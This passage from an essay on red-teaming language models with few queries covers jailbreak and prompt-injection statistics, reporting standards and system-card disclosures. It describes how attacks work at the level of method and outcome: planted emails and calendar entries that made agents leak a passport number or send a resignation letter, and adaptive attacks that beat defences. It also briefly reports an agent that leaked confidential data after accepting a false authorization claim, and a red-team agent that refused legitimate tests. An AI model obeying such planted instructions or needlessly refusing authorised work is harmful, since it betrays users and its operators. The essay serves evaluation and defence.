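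False successes can also look like new types. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an audit in which only about 60% of the responses flagged by an automatic judge were real failures. At that rate, about 20 of 50 flagged responses would be mistakes, and each mistake that resembled no other flagged response would add a singleton.

Like the bound for zero successes, the estimate requires random, independent draws, which a clever search doesn't provide. If an attacker uses one trick for all fifty failures, there are no singletons and the estimated missing mass is zero. A search that avoids repeating itself, as Lee and colleagues' does, could produce fifty singletons and an estimate of 100% on the same target. In both cases the figure mainly reflects how the attacker searched. Deleting duplicates from the log also produces an estimate of 100%, because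 every remaining failure is then a singleton.

Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose tasks are distributed differently from those in real use, including tests that select tasks adaptively, as long as the difference is known. An attack that a person invents on the spot has no known probability, so the extension doesn't cover ordinary manual red-teaming.

The tester could set aside some queries for a random sample, but a small sample rarely contains enough failures for a useful estimate. If 5% of realistic requests cause a failure, twenty random requests produce one failure on average. A single failure is always a singleton, so the estimate is 100%. With no failures, the formula divides zero by zero.

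Even a perfect random sample can reveal only what the chosen source of queries can produce. Böhme notes that his estimates apply only to inputs that AFL could generate. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports jailbreak results against a Llama model with a defence called SAGE. An attack that makes random surface changes to a request succeeded on 3.0% of goals in 100 attempts per goal, while a different attack, labelled "code" in the results, succeeded on 67.0%. A tester who used only surface changes could have collected failures until no new types appeared and still missed most of what the other attack would find.

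When a test uses few queries, a high estimate of what it missed is a good reason to keep looking, unless the tester was avoiding repeats, but a low estimate is only weak support for stopping.

### Failures that a few queries will usually miss

Testing with few queries misses some failures because they rarely occur on any single attempt. In the same experiments, random surface changes to requests succeeded against Llama without a defence on 11.3% of goals at the first attempt and on 89.0% within 100 attempts.

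Long conversations use up the budget quickly. Twenty queries allow only two ten-turn conversations. The TEMPEST replication used more than 240 model calls per goal against resistant models. This figure shows how many calls it can take to search through conversations, but not how many failures appear only in long ones.

Testing agents also takes a lot of compute, because each attempt means running the whole task. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded on 10.4% of tasks against Qwen3.6-35B at the first attempt. When Damianakis and Psounis kept refining the attack, the rate rose to 68.2% within 601 attempts. A tester who ran each task once would have seen less than a sixth of those failures.

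Rare triggers are even harder to find, because a near miss may look exactly like normal behaviour. If one phrase out of a million sets off a hidden behaviour, twenty random guesses have a 0.002% chance of finding it. Even with 48 possible image classifiers, Hwang and Seok's hit-or-miss search could take 47 queries. The audit by Iyer and colleagues leaves out backdoors planted during training, so covering its whole grid would still miss them.

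An attacker can find some weaknesses only after studying the target. PIMiner, a rival system in the *AUTOPI* comparison, spent about two GPU-hours building a library of strategies against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo's tasks. It then succeeded on 31.9% of tasks at the first attempt, about three times the rate of the standard attack. Some of that advantage may come from the model that writes PIMiner's attacks rather than from the time spent studying Qwen. Damianakis and Psounis also cite tests of twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Once attackers adapted to the defences, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of them.

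## When a few queries are enough for a decision

A few queries are often enough to stop a release, because one confirmed failure can settle the matter. They are rarely enough to approve one. The case for few-query testing has four premises:

1. Some serious failures appear within a few queries.
2. The tester can reach a verdict in time.
3. The result changes what somebody does.
4. A larger test would come too late or cost too much.

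The first three hold in many situations, but automated tools have weakened the fourth.

### Failures that appear early

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that chooses and runs attacks after a person explains the goal in ordinary language. They tried three attack methods on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. Two methods succeeded 100% of the time and averaged about nine trials per goal. The third, TAP, succeeded 96% of the time and averaged 25 trials.

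These results are weak evidence about models trained to resist attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested several OpenAI models with an attacking model trained to find prompt injections. The attacking model succeeded less often against each newer model, and less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, even though it could try out attacks on the target before submitting one. A tester with twenty queries and no prepared attacks would probably find nothing.

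But an attack that takes thousands of queries to find may take only one to use. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, needed 2,160 queries to develop a calendar entry that made Gemini 2.5 Flash leak a user's passport number. The finished text then worked in 94.6% of conversations not used to develop it. Wallace and colleagues' attacker likewise practised in a simulation before it attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The first premise therefore holds more often for testers who start with a stock of recent attacks.

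### A verdict in time

Twenty queries to a chatbot take only a few minutes. Sending them in parallel is faster, but then testers can't use one response to improve the next query. That matters least when there are few queries. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that refined its input after each response with one that made the same number of independent attempts. Refinement had a higher success rate, and its advantage grew with the number of calls.

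The main objection is that a fast automatic judge may be wrong. A person can check twenty chatbot responses the same day, but agent tasks take longer, because one run may last an hour and leave a long record of actions to check. Twenty runs done one after another would take most of a day, not counting the review.

### A result that changes something

In December 2025, a finding from automated red-teaming led OpenAI to update the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one attack that the red-teaming system found. An email planted in a user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

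The Atlas case supports the third premise for red-teaming in general but not for small tests, because OpenAI's attacker was trained at large scale. A few-query result is also easy to dismiss. A developer can call one successful attack a fluke if they want to release the model, or say that twenty refusals are too few if they want to wait. If the developer would make the same choice after either result, the test has no value for that decision. The tester and the developer should therefore agree before the test on what the developer will do after each result.

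### Would a larger test be too slow?

In Dheekonda and colleagues' test of Llama 4 Scout, a single operator ran 674 attacks in roughly three hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. The operator only described the goals and reviewed the results, while the team's agent made 7,727 trials across 68 goals, or about 114 per goal. At that pace, twenty trials take less than half a minute. If a decision about a similar chatbot can wait three hours, testers have time for far more than twenty queries.

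Saving money is also a weak reason to limit queries when the target is cheap to query. Shi and colleagues put the cost of developing a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10, although some of their searches took tens of thousands of queries.

Human review time is often the main limit on red-teaming. Dheekonda and colleagues' agent produced 573 findings and rated 232 of them critical. At five minutes each, a person would need about 19 hours to check the critical ones and 48 hours to check them all. Help Net Security concludes that the valuable skill is now deciding which of several hundred automated findings matter, and warns that some may be scoring errors.

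The study's headline success rate of 85% shows why someone has to check the findings. The rate matches 573 findings divided by 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks (59.5%) were full jailbreaks and another 20 were partial. The other 152 findings appear to be low-scoring responses that the same results classify as refusals. The same model also wrote and judged the attacks.

Delay and money matter more when each attempt is slow or expensive. Suppose one run of an agent task takes an hour and costs $5. Twenty runs would cost $100, while 7,727 would cost nearly $39,000. Time is also short during an incident, or when the developer needs broad coverage by tomorrow. Dheekonda and colleagues say that a full assessment with all their attack types and harm categories takes days, not hours.

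Automation can also leave gaps that more queries won't fill. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because the model behind it treats the goal as harmful. He also said that skilled people still do better at unfamiliar kinds of attack and at deception that depends heavily on context. An expert with only an hour to spare may therefore find something with twenty well-chosen queries that thousands of automated ones would miss.

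The fourth premise is therefore weakest for chatbots that are cheap to query, where a tester can run many queries and have a person check a sample of the results. It is stronger for slow agent tasks, outside testers with strict rate limits, and subjects that few people are qualified to judge.

### What developers do

The continuous testing that large developers have described uses far more than a few queries.

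| Developer and system | Scale of the search | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Flash, May 2025 | 1,560 to 12,519 queries to find the best injection in each successful search | Success rates fell by an average of 47 points from Gemini 2.0, but one attack still reached 94.6% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Atlas, December 2025 | Not published | Found a new class of prompt injection, which led to a security update |
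| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Attacking model trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model | Success rate below 4% in one exercise |

Google DeepMind has run its attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. Shi and colleagues say manual testing found the first successful injections but couldn't keep up with model development. OpenAI gives its attacker access to the target's private reasoning, which outside attackers don't have, hoping to find weaknesses before they do. In its account of the Atlas update, OpenAI doesn't say how many queries the search took or how far the update reduced attacks' success rate.

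These companies evidently don't consider larger tests too slow or expensive. For a developer that already runs larger tests, a few-query test is useful mainly between those runs.

### Four uses for a small test

| Use | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a known failure stays fixed | Close the case for that attack, but not for the weakness behind it | Reopen the repair and consider holding the release |
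| Screening a new version before release | Go on to the next planned check | Hold the version and run a longer test |
| Choosing where a longer test should look | Give the area lower priority, but don't drop it | Start the longer test there |
| Probing a running system | Leave it running and add the result to the record | Investigate, and restore the previous version if the failure is serious |

A small query budget is most useful for rechecking a known failure, because the tester already has an attack that worked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack a red team discovers into an automated test that each new version must pass. The number of attempts needed depends on how often the attack succeeded before the repair. To keep the chance of passing an ineffective repair below 5%, the tester needs two attempts for an attack that worked 90% of the time,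 five for one that worked half the time and 29 for one that worked 10% of the time.

A partial repair can still pass a five-attempt test. If it cuts the attack's success probability from 50% to 5% per attempt, the attack has a 77% chance of failing all five times. One confirmed success shows that the repair is incomplete, but the repair may still have made the attack less likely to work.

A tester who is using a few queries to plan a longer test should spread them across many areas of concern. Suppose there are ten areas and two queries for each. An area where 30% of attempts succeed has a 51% chance of producing at least one success. An area with no successes could still have a success probability as high as 78%, so it should get lower priority but stay in the plan. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes a similar sequence at Amazon. Human evaluators first identify prompts that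 may cause violations. A model then writes new prompts based on these, and the successful ones become the starting point for the next round.

A short trial is less useful for choosing which model to use as the attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones, so a tester who stopped early would have seen little difference between them.

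### A release alarm on twenty attempts

Suppose an attack succeeded in 1% of attempts on the old version of a chatbot, and the developer wants to know whether an update has raised that to 5%. The tester makes twenty independent attempts on the new version and raises an alarm if any succeeds. The chance of detecting the rise is

$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%,$$

and the chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 1% is

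$$1-0.99^{20}=18\%.$$

The alarm therefore misses more than a third of such rises and sounds after nearly one in five harmless updates. Requiring two successes reduces false alarms, but then the alarm misses most of the rises. A better rule is to make more attempts after the first success.

| Rule | False alarm at 1% | Detection at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Any success in 20 attempts | 18% | 64% |
| At least two successes in 20 attempts | 2% | 26% |
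| Any success in 20, then at least three in 100 more | 1% | 57% |

The two-stage rule in the last row takes an average of only 38 attempts when the rate hasn't changed, because the second stage is usually unnecessary. It assumes the developer can delay the release while the extra attempts run. It also assumes somebody has already measured the old rate, and telling 1% from 5% with any confidence takes far more than twenty attempts. A few-query alarm can therefore only supplement an earlier large test.

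Whether the single-stage alarm should change the decision depends on how common such rises are. Suppose one update in ten raises the rate to 5% and the others leave it at 1%. The chance that the rate has risen is then 28% after an alarm and about 5% after a clean test. A developer who would hold a release at a 20% risk should act on the alarm. With only twenty attempts, a developer who would hold it only above 50% would release after either result, and one who would hold it at 3% would wait after either result.

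### Twenty attempts a day

If a tester makes 20 attempts a day for 15 days and all 300 fail, the 95% upper bound on the success probability falls from 13.9% after the first day to about 1%. But the tester shouldn't simply repeat the one-success alarm each day, because if the rate stays at 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 15 days is 95%.

Adding up the results works much better. If seven or more successes in 300 attempts trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 3% when the true success rate is 1%, and the chance of detecting a true rate of 5% is over 99%. A developer who can't wait 15 days could use a sequential test, which allows a check after every attempt.

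These calculations assume that the target stays the same. Suppose an update at the end of day 12 raises the success rate from 1% to 5%. Only 60 of the 300 attempts then test the new version, and the chance of reaching seven successes is about 30%, compared with over 99% if all 300 had tested it. If no attempt succeeded, the 1% upper bound from all 300 would also be misleading, because the last 60 alone give an upper bound of 4.9% for the version now in service.

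Running systems change without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 model endpoints (the addresses where providers offer their models) every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). At Fireworks, the provider with the highest rate, each endpoint changed about 2.2 times a year, which gives roughly a 9% chance that an endpoint will change during a 15-day test. They also mention three incidents in 2025 in which somebody altered the hidden instructions of the Grok chatbot on X. Daily probing could catch a sudden change like that if the probes test the affected behaviour.

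A tester can use a cheap check to detect when the model has changed and the count should restart. Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter, ask for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply and compare the probabilities of the most likely tokens with those from earlier checks. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking every hour for a year costs $0.14, compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods in their comparison. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, reveal these probabilities. The check also can't show whether a change made the model less safe. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only ordinary access. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts and adds up evidence of changed behaviour as the results arrive.

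The probes need to vary as well, because 300 attempts with the same twenty prompts reveal nothing about any others.

### Repairing the probes instead of the weakness

If developers know which twenty prompts a test will use, they can, deliberately or not, make all twenty fail without fixing the weakness behind them. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes the common practice of using an automated attacker to find prompts that work, then training the model to resist them. Wallace and colleagues warn that when the set of prompts is small, the model quickly overfits to the attack patterns in it and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

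Shi and colleagues were nearly misled in this way. Their fixed set of 1,799 prompts, containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, succeeded 92% of the time on that model. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, the figure fell to 18%. They then developed new injections against Gemini 2.5. The table shows the success rate of each attack method's best injection for stealing a passport number.

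| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (one model writes, another suggests changes) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (adds random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training had included attacks through the email function but none through the calendar. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points for email but only five for the calendar, which suggests that some of the resistance was specific to email. Beam search showed the opposite pattern, so the training also protected the calendar against some attacks. A tester who used only beam search on the calendar would have reported that the problem was gone.

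These figures aren't directly comparable with the 18%, which is an average over many prompts, five tools and several kinds of private data. Even so, Shi and colleagues conclude that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had used only the fixed set.

The results for GPT-5.6 also depended heavily on the test. After a reviewer corrected one wrong verdict, the results showed that it had resisted every attack in a collection people wrote for the 2025 competition. On stronger sets that OpenAI kept out of training, its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Damianakis and Psounis argue that as models become harder to attack, a fixed benchmark increasingly measures how old its attacks are.

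In a small test, the tester can guard against overfitting by keeping some probes secret. Suppose a tester has 40 comparable probes that all succeed, chooses 20 at random to show the developers and keeps the rest secret. After the repair, none of the 20 known probes succeeds, but six of the secret ones do. If the repair had worked equally well on both groups, all six successes would fall in the secret group only about 1% of the time, so the repair probably works better on the probes the developers saw than on others that exploit the same weakness. Once the developers have seen the secret probes, the tester needs new ones for the next round.

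New probes should differ in more than wording. Mao, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Agent Hacks Agent* that stored attacks record where an agent failed but not the conditions that made the failure possible. A tester who knows that an agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an email could try a calendar entry, a shared document and a web page, each with a different harmful action. Some probes should also use a different attack method. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same attack algorithms to train Gemini 2.5 and to test it, so their results can't show how well the model would resist other methods.

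## How to report a few-query red-team test

A success rate of 15% could come from one attempt at each of 1,000 goals or from five attempts at each of 20. The first result is far more precise, but the second allows for an attacker who keeps trying. A report on a small test has to make clear which kind of figure it gives and how reliable that figure is.

### The probabilistic threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend starting with a *probabilistic threat model*, which sets out what the tester wants to measure. It has three parts:

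$$\mathcal{M}=(s,\ \mathcal{D},\ \mathcal{C}).$$

The *success criteria*, *s*, determine whether a response *R* to a goal *P* counts as undesired behaviour. Testers usually can't apply *s* directly, so they use a judge, which only approximates it. Their conclusions are still supposed to be about *s*.

The *goal distribution*, 𝒟, defines which goals matter and how much weight each gets. A tester's list of goals is a sample from it. The *conditions*, 𝒞, cover the attacker's resources and access, including whether the attacker developed the attack on the target itself or on another model.

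The tester also has to choose how to combine the verdicts on separate attempts. If one success is enough, ASR@k estimates the chance that a goal drawn from 𝒟 meets *s* at least once in *k* attempts.

A precise threat model can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesired. Everyone could apply the rule the same way, but the resulting success rate would have nothing to do with safety.

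They make four recommendations for tests whose success rates people will compare:

1. Define what the test measures, for example with a threat model.
2. Choose estimands that are comparable and that would support the intended conclusion. The best of 392 responses and a single response fail this requirement.
3. Check that a response that complies with each request would really meet the success criteria.
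4. Report the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method, and correct the success rates if the errors differ significantly.

The third recommendation matters because lists of harmful requests often include harmless ones. Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which they said OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, been borderline for seven and been clearly allowed for two.

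For the fourth, they cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored one attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

### What to report

| Item | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Budget per goal and in total | Reading "20 queries" as 20 per goal when the whole test had 20 |
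| What counts as a query | Treating a ten-turn conversation as equal to one message |
| Access given to the tester | Assuming an outsider could repeat a result that relied on the target's private reasoning |
| Fixed or adaptive search | Treating inputs chosen to cause failures as a random sample |
| Preparation cost | Calling an attack cheap when it took thousands of earlier calls to develop |
| Stopping rule | Mistaking a test that stopped at the first success for one that ran to its full length |
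| ASR at several values of *k* | Ranking two models or attacks on a number of attempts that happens to favour one |
| Intervals | Treating 3 successes on 20 goals as exactly 15% |
| Judge errors for each target | Mistaking a difference in the judge's errors for a difference in safety |
| Coverage table | Taking a long list of queries for a broad test |
| Untested areas | Reading "no failures found" as "no failures" where nobody looked |
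| Logs | Having to rerun the test to answer a question about it |

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports success rates for one, three and five attempts per goal from the same runs. It also reports the tokens used by the attacks separately from those used to decide which attack to try next.

A tester who wants to credit successes to the attack method also has to repeat the original requests for comparison, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. For 20 goals and five attempts at each, that means up to 100 more queries. A tester who can't run that many can still report the failures.

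A report should describe its success criteria in at least a sentence, because they can change the result more than anything else in the report. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when a language model checked for specific and convincing answers. They also reviewed 50 responses from Vicuna and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English. Wan and colleagues also ask researchers to report how they chose and validated their judges.

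Logs are the one item a tester can't add after the test. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because the logs of earlier ones weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every input and response in order, the scores that stopped the search, and any failed calls and retries. They acknowledge that their own study has no saved attempt histories.

For agents, the log should also show whether the attack achieved its goal. *GreyZone* (2026) describes an automated attacker that used an application's diagnostic messages to improve its request for a secret credential. The credential never appeared in a reply, so the attack failed, and a report that counted every cooperative step as a success would have overstated the result. In another application, an agent refused at first, then accepted a false claim of authorization and contacted a second agent.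 The records confirmed that confidential information had leaked, which a report based only on the first refusal would have missed.

A tester who only wants to report that a failure exists can use a much shorter list. For each finding, the red-teaming platform built by Dheekonda and colleagues records the input, the response, the attack method, a severity rating and a link to the full conversation. The tester should add the target's version and how often the attack worked when repeated. Wei and colleagues include this reproducibility rate among their standard measures.

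### A specimen report

Suppose a tester has two days to examine a new version of a customer-service chatbot that can also read uploaded documents. The tester chooses 20 goals and allows up to five queries for each.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target and access | New version, through the public interface, with its normal safeguards on; the tester sees only the answer text |
| Success | A response that someone could use to cause the harm without further work |
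| Goals | 20, drawn at random from the company's list of 400 |
| Query | One message in a new conversation, with one response |
| Budget | Up to 5 queries per goal and 100 in total; 92 used |
| Search | Adaptive: a plain request, then up to four rewrites by an attacking model, which starts afresh for each goal |
| Preparation | None; the attacking model is a standard open model |
| Stopping rule | First confirmed success on a goal, or five queries |
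| Judge | One person judged each response before the next query; a second person read all 92 and agreed with every verdict |
| ASR@1 | 1 of 20 goals: 5% (95% interval 0.1% to 25%) |
| ASR@2 | 2 of 20 goals: 10% (1% to 32%) |
| ASR@5 | 3 of 20 goals: 15% (3% to 38%) |
| Logs | All inputs, responses and verdicts, held by the company's security team |

The three successes took 1, 2 and 4 queries, and the other 17 goals took 85, for a total of 92. The intervals use the exact Clopper–Pearson method. They apply to the company's full list because the tester drew the goals from it at random and the attacking model carried nothing over from one goal to the next.

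The coverage table gives the number of queries in each cell, with successes in brackets.

| Harm | Plain request | Role play | Rewording | Instructions in an uploaded document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (8 goals) | 8 (0) | 15 (1) | 13 (1) | **none** |
| Malware (5 goals) | 5 (0) | 20 (0) | **none** | **none** |
| Harassment (7 goals) | 7 (1) | 10 (0) | 14 (0) | **none** |
| Private data (0 goals) | **none** | **none** | **none** | **none** |

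Half of the 16 cells are empty. The private-data row is empty by chance. If 20 of the 400 goals concern private data, a random draw of 20 goals misses all of them about 35% of the time. The tester could prevent this by drawing some goals from each category and weighting the results. The last column is empty because the protocol didn't include uploaded documents, so more queries of the same kind wouldn't fill it.

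The report's conclusion could then read:

> Within five queries per goal, this attack achieved 3 of 20 goals drawn at random from our list (15%; 95% interval 3% to 38%). We did not test private data, instructions in uploaded documents or longer attacks.

That is enough to justify fixing the three failures. It doesn't show that the chatbot is safe against other attacks or safer than the previous version. Even if the previous version had failed on 6 of 20 goals under the same protocol, the difference could be due to chance, because two equally vulnerable versions would differ by at least that much about 45% of the time.

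A company that wanted to release the chatbot might summarise the same data differently:

> In 92 attacks, our chatbot's defences held 97% of the time across every major category of harm.

The 97% is correct, since 89 of the 92 queries failed. But an attacker with five tries cares about whether any of them achieves the goal, and the figure doesn't measure that. The stopping rule also favours the company, because each goal the attack never achieved adds five failed queries, while a goal achieved on the first query adds none. The claim about every major category is false, because nobody tested private data.

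A critic could mislead readers in the other direction by writing that attackers needed only 2.3 queries to break the chatbot. That is the average for the three successes, and it leaves out the 17 goals on which all five queries failed.

### What system cards disclose

Some developers already report success rates for more than one number of attempts. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, reports these rates for prompt injection. The table shows the results with extended thinking on.

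| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Same, with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Reporting both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success is useful. Coding and computer use look equally safe by the first measure, but attacks succeeded at least once in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. The browser figures aren't directly comparable with the others because the attacker had 10 attempts instead of 200.

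The card also describes the test conditions unusually well. Anthropic says that its attackers could optimise against the test scenarios and try many times, advantages that real attackers usually lack. In the coding test, the attacker was trained against earlier models and then used on the new ones. An attacker trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

These tables' main omission is uncertainty. Anthropic marks the best and second-best scores and notes that the marks ignore the margin of error, but it gives no intervals. It does give margins for some other results in the same card, such as multi-turn tests on elections. When Anthropic switched on an extra safeguard for Claude Mythos 5, the number of coding scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from 8 to 11, although the share of successful attempts fell slightly. The rise is probably due to chance, and with an interval,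 readers would have known not to make much of it.

An interval would also help with the result of 0 out of 129. If the scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share in which an attacker succeeds within ten attempts would be 2.3%. But Anthropic selected the scenarios, so the bound doesn't apply to ordinary browsing.

The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on this zero. But Opus 5 reached zero only with auto mode, a set of safeguards around the model. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when Opus 5 used extended thinking and 15 when it didn't. Auto mode also reduced the figure for Mythos 5 from 71 scenarios to none, and for the older Opus 4.8 from 81 to one. The zero is therefore due mostly to the safeguards, not to Opus 5.

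The same card reports results on a shared benchmark of indirect prompt injection at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. An attacker's chance of success rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% with 15 against Opus 5, and from 3.1% to 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards. Anthropic also warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because the attacks came from a competition in which people had attacked that model.

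Comparisons over time are harder. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an earlier benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.6 on a system with a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards. The Opus 5 benchmark used different attacks, tasks and maximum numbers of attempts from these tests, so a fall from 63% to 2.0% doesn't measure Anthropic's progress.

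Readers can misread a result even when it is described carefully. In an earlier post about browser agents, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported a success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. According to the note under the chart, the rate is the share of attacks the model encountered that succeeded. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If attempts were independent, that chance could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76%, depending on how much the environments differed.

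The same problem affects any robustness score quoted without a number of attempts. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes the 97.13% score to OpenAI. If the score describes single attempts that are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once about 35% of the time. If it already allows for 15 tries, the attacker would succeed less than 3% of the time.

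Independent testing can make the numbers easier to compare. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attacks succeeded within 15 tries in anywhere from 2.3% of prompt-injection tests (for Google's Gemini 4 Argon) to 94.3% (for an open model from Nvidia). A gap that wide is unlikely to depend on the choice of 15 tries, but the order of models with similar scores might.

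### Rules from public bodies

Developers still have a lot of freedom in what they report. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most risk management for general-purpose AI was voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to require some practices by law. They also counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how each company plans to manage risk. A company could follow its framework and still publish a success rate without saying how many attempts it allowed.

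Public bodies can also influence reporting by helping to build tests. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with Gray Swan and several developers on the benchmark in the Opus 5 card. If other developers also publish results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts, readers can compare them without any new rule. For a few-query test, reporting the rate at one attempt, at the full budget and at one point in between would also let readers compare results.

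### Does a full report help attackers?

An attacker could use parts of a full report. The successful inputs are the most obvious danger, followed by any harmful responses. The coverage table is also sensitive, because it shows which techniques worked and which areas nobody has tested. A fraudster who read the table in the specimen report would learn to start with role play or rewording.

Most items on the reporting list carry little of this risk. The query budget, stopping rule, intervals and judge's error rates help a reader interpret the result without revealing which prompts an attacker should use. A company that publishes only a success rate for security reasons therefore withholds much more than it needs to.

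Testers can release the sensitive parts of a report in stages. The developer gets everything immediately, an outside auditor gets the logs under an agreement, and the public gets the totals right away and the detailed coverage table once the developer has fixed the failures. Nguyen and colleagues similarly ask researchers to preserve what an audit needs while handling sensitive outputs with care. Developers can also publish selected examples, as Wallace and colleagues did with sample conversations containing prompt injections.

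A company could use staged disclosure to hide embarrassing results, so it should state in the public report what it has withheld, why, and who has seen it. Someone with access to the private records should also check that the public version is fair.

Anthropic tried a version of this check on the alignment section of the Opus 5 card. It gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important, apart from details the company might withhold to avoid drawing attention to ways of misusing the model. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but found two main shortcomings, one of which was that it didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents. Anthropic revised the section and published the review. This is weaker than an outside audit because the reviewer was Anthropic's own model. For a small test, a human auditor could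 do the same check from the logs in a few hours.

### Will anybody read it?

Long reports go unread, or at least get reduced to one number. The Opus 4.6 card ran to 212 pages, according to VentureBeat, and few people deciding whether to use a model will read that much. It is better to put a one-line summary at the top and the full record after it, because specialists need the details to check the result.

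The summary line should include the number of goals, the number of attempts at each, the interval and the most important gap. The conclusion of the specimen report does this in two sentences. For the browser result in the Opus 5 card, a suitable line would be: "With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in 129 selected scenarios with ten attempts at each; without added safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 to 15 of them." This is nearly as short as the headline and shows that the zero depends on the safeguards.
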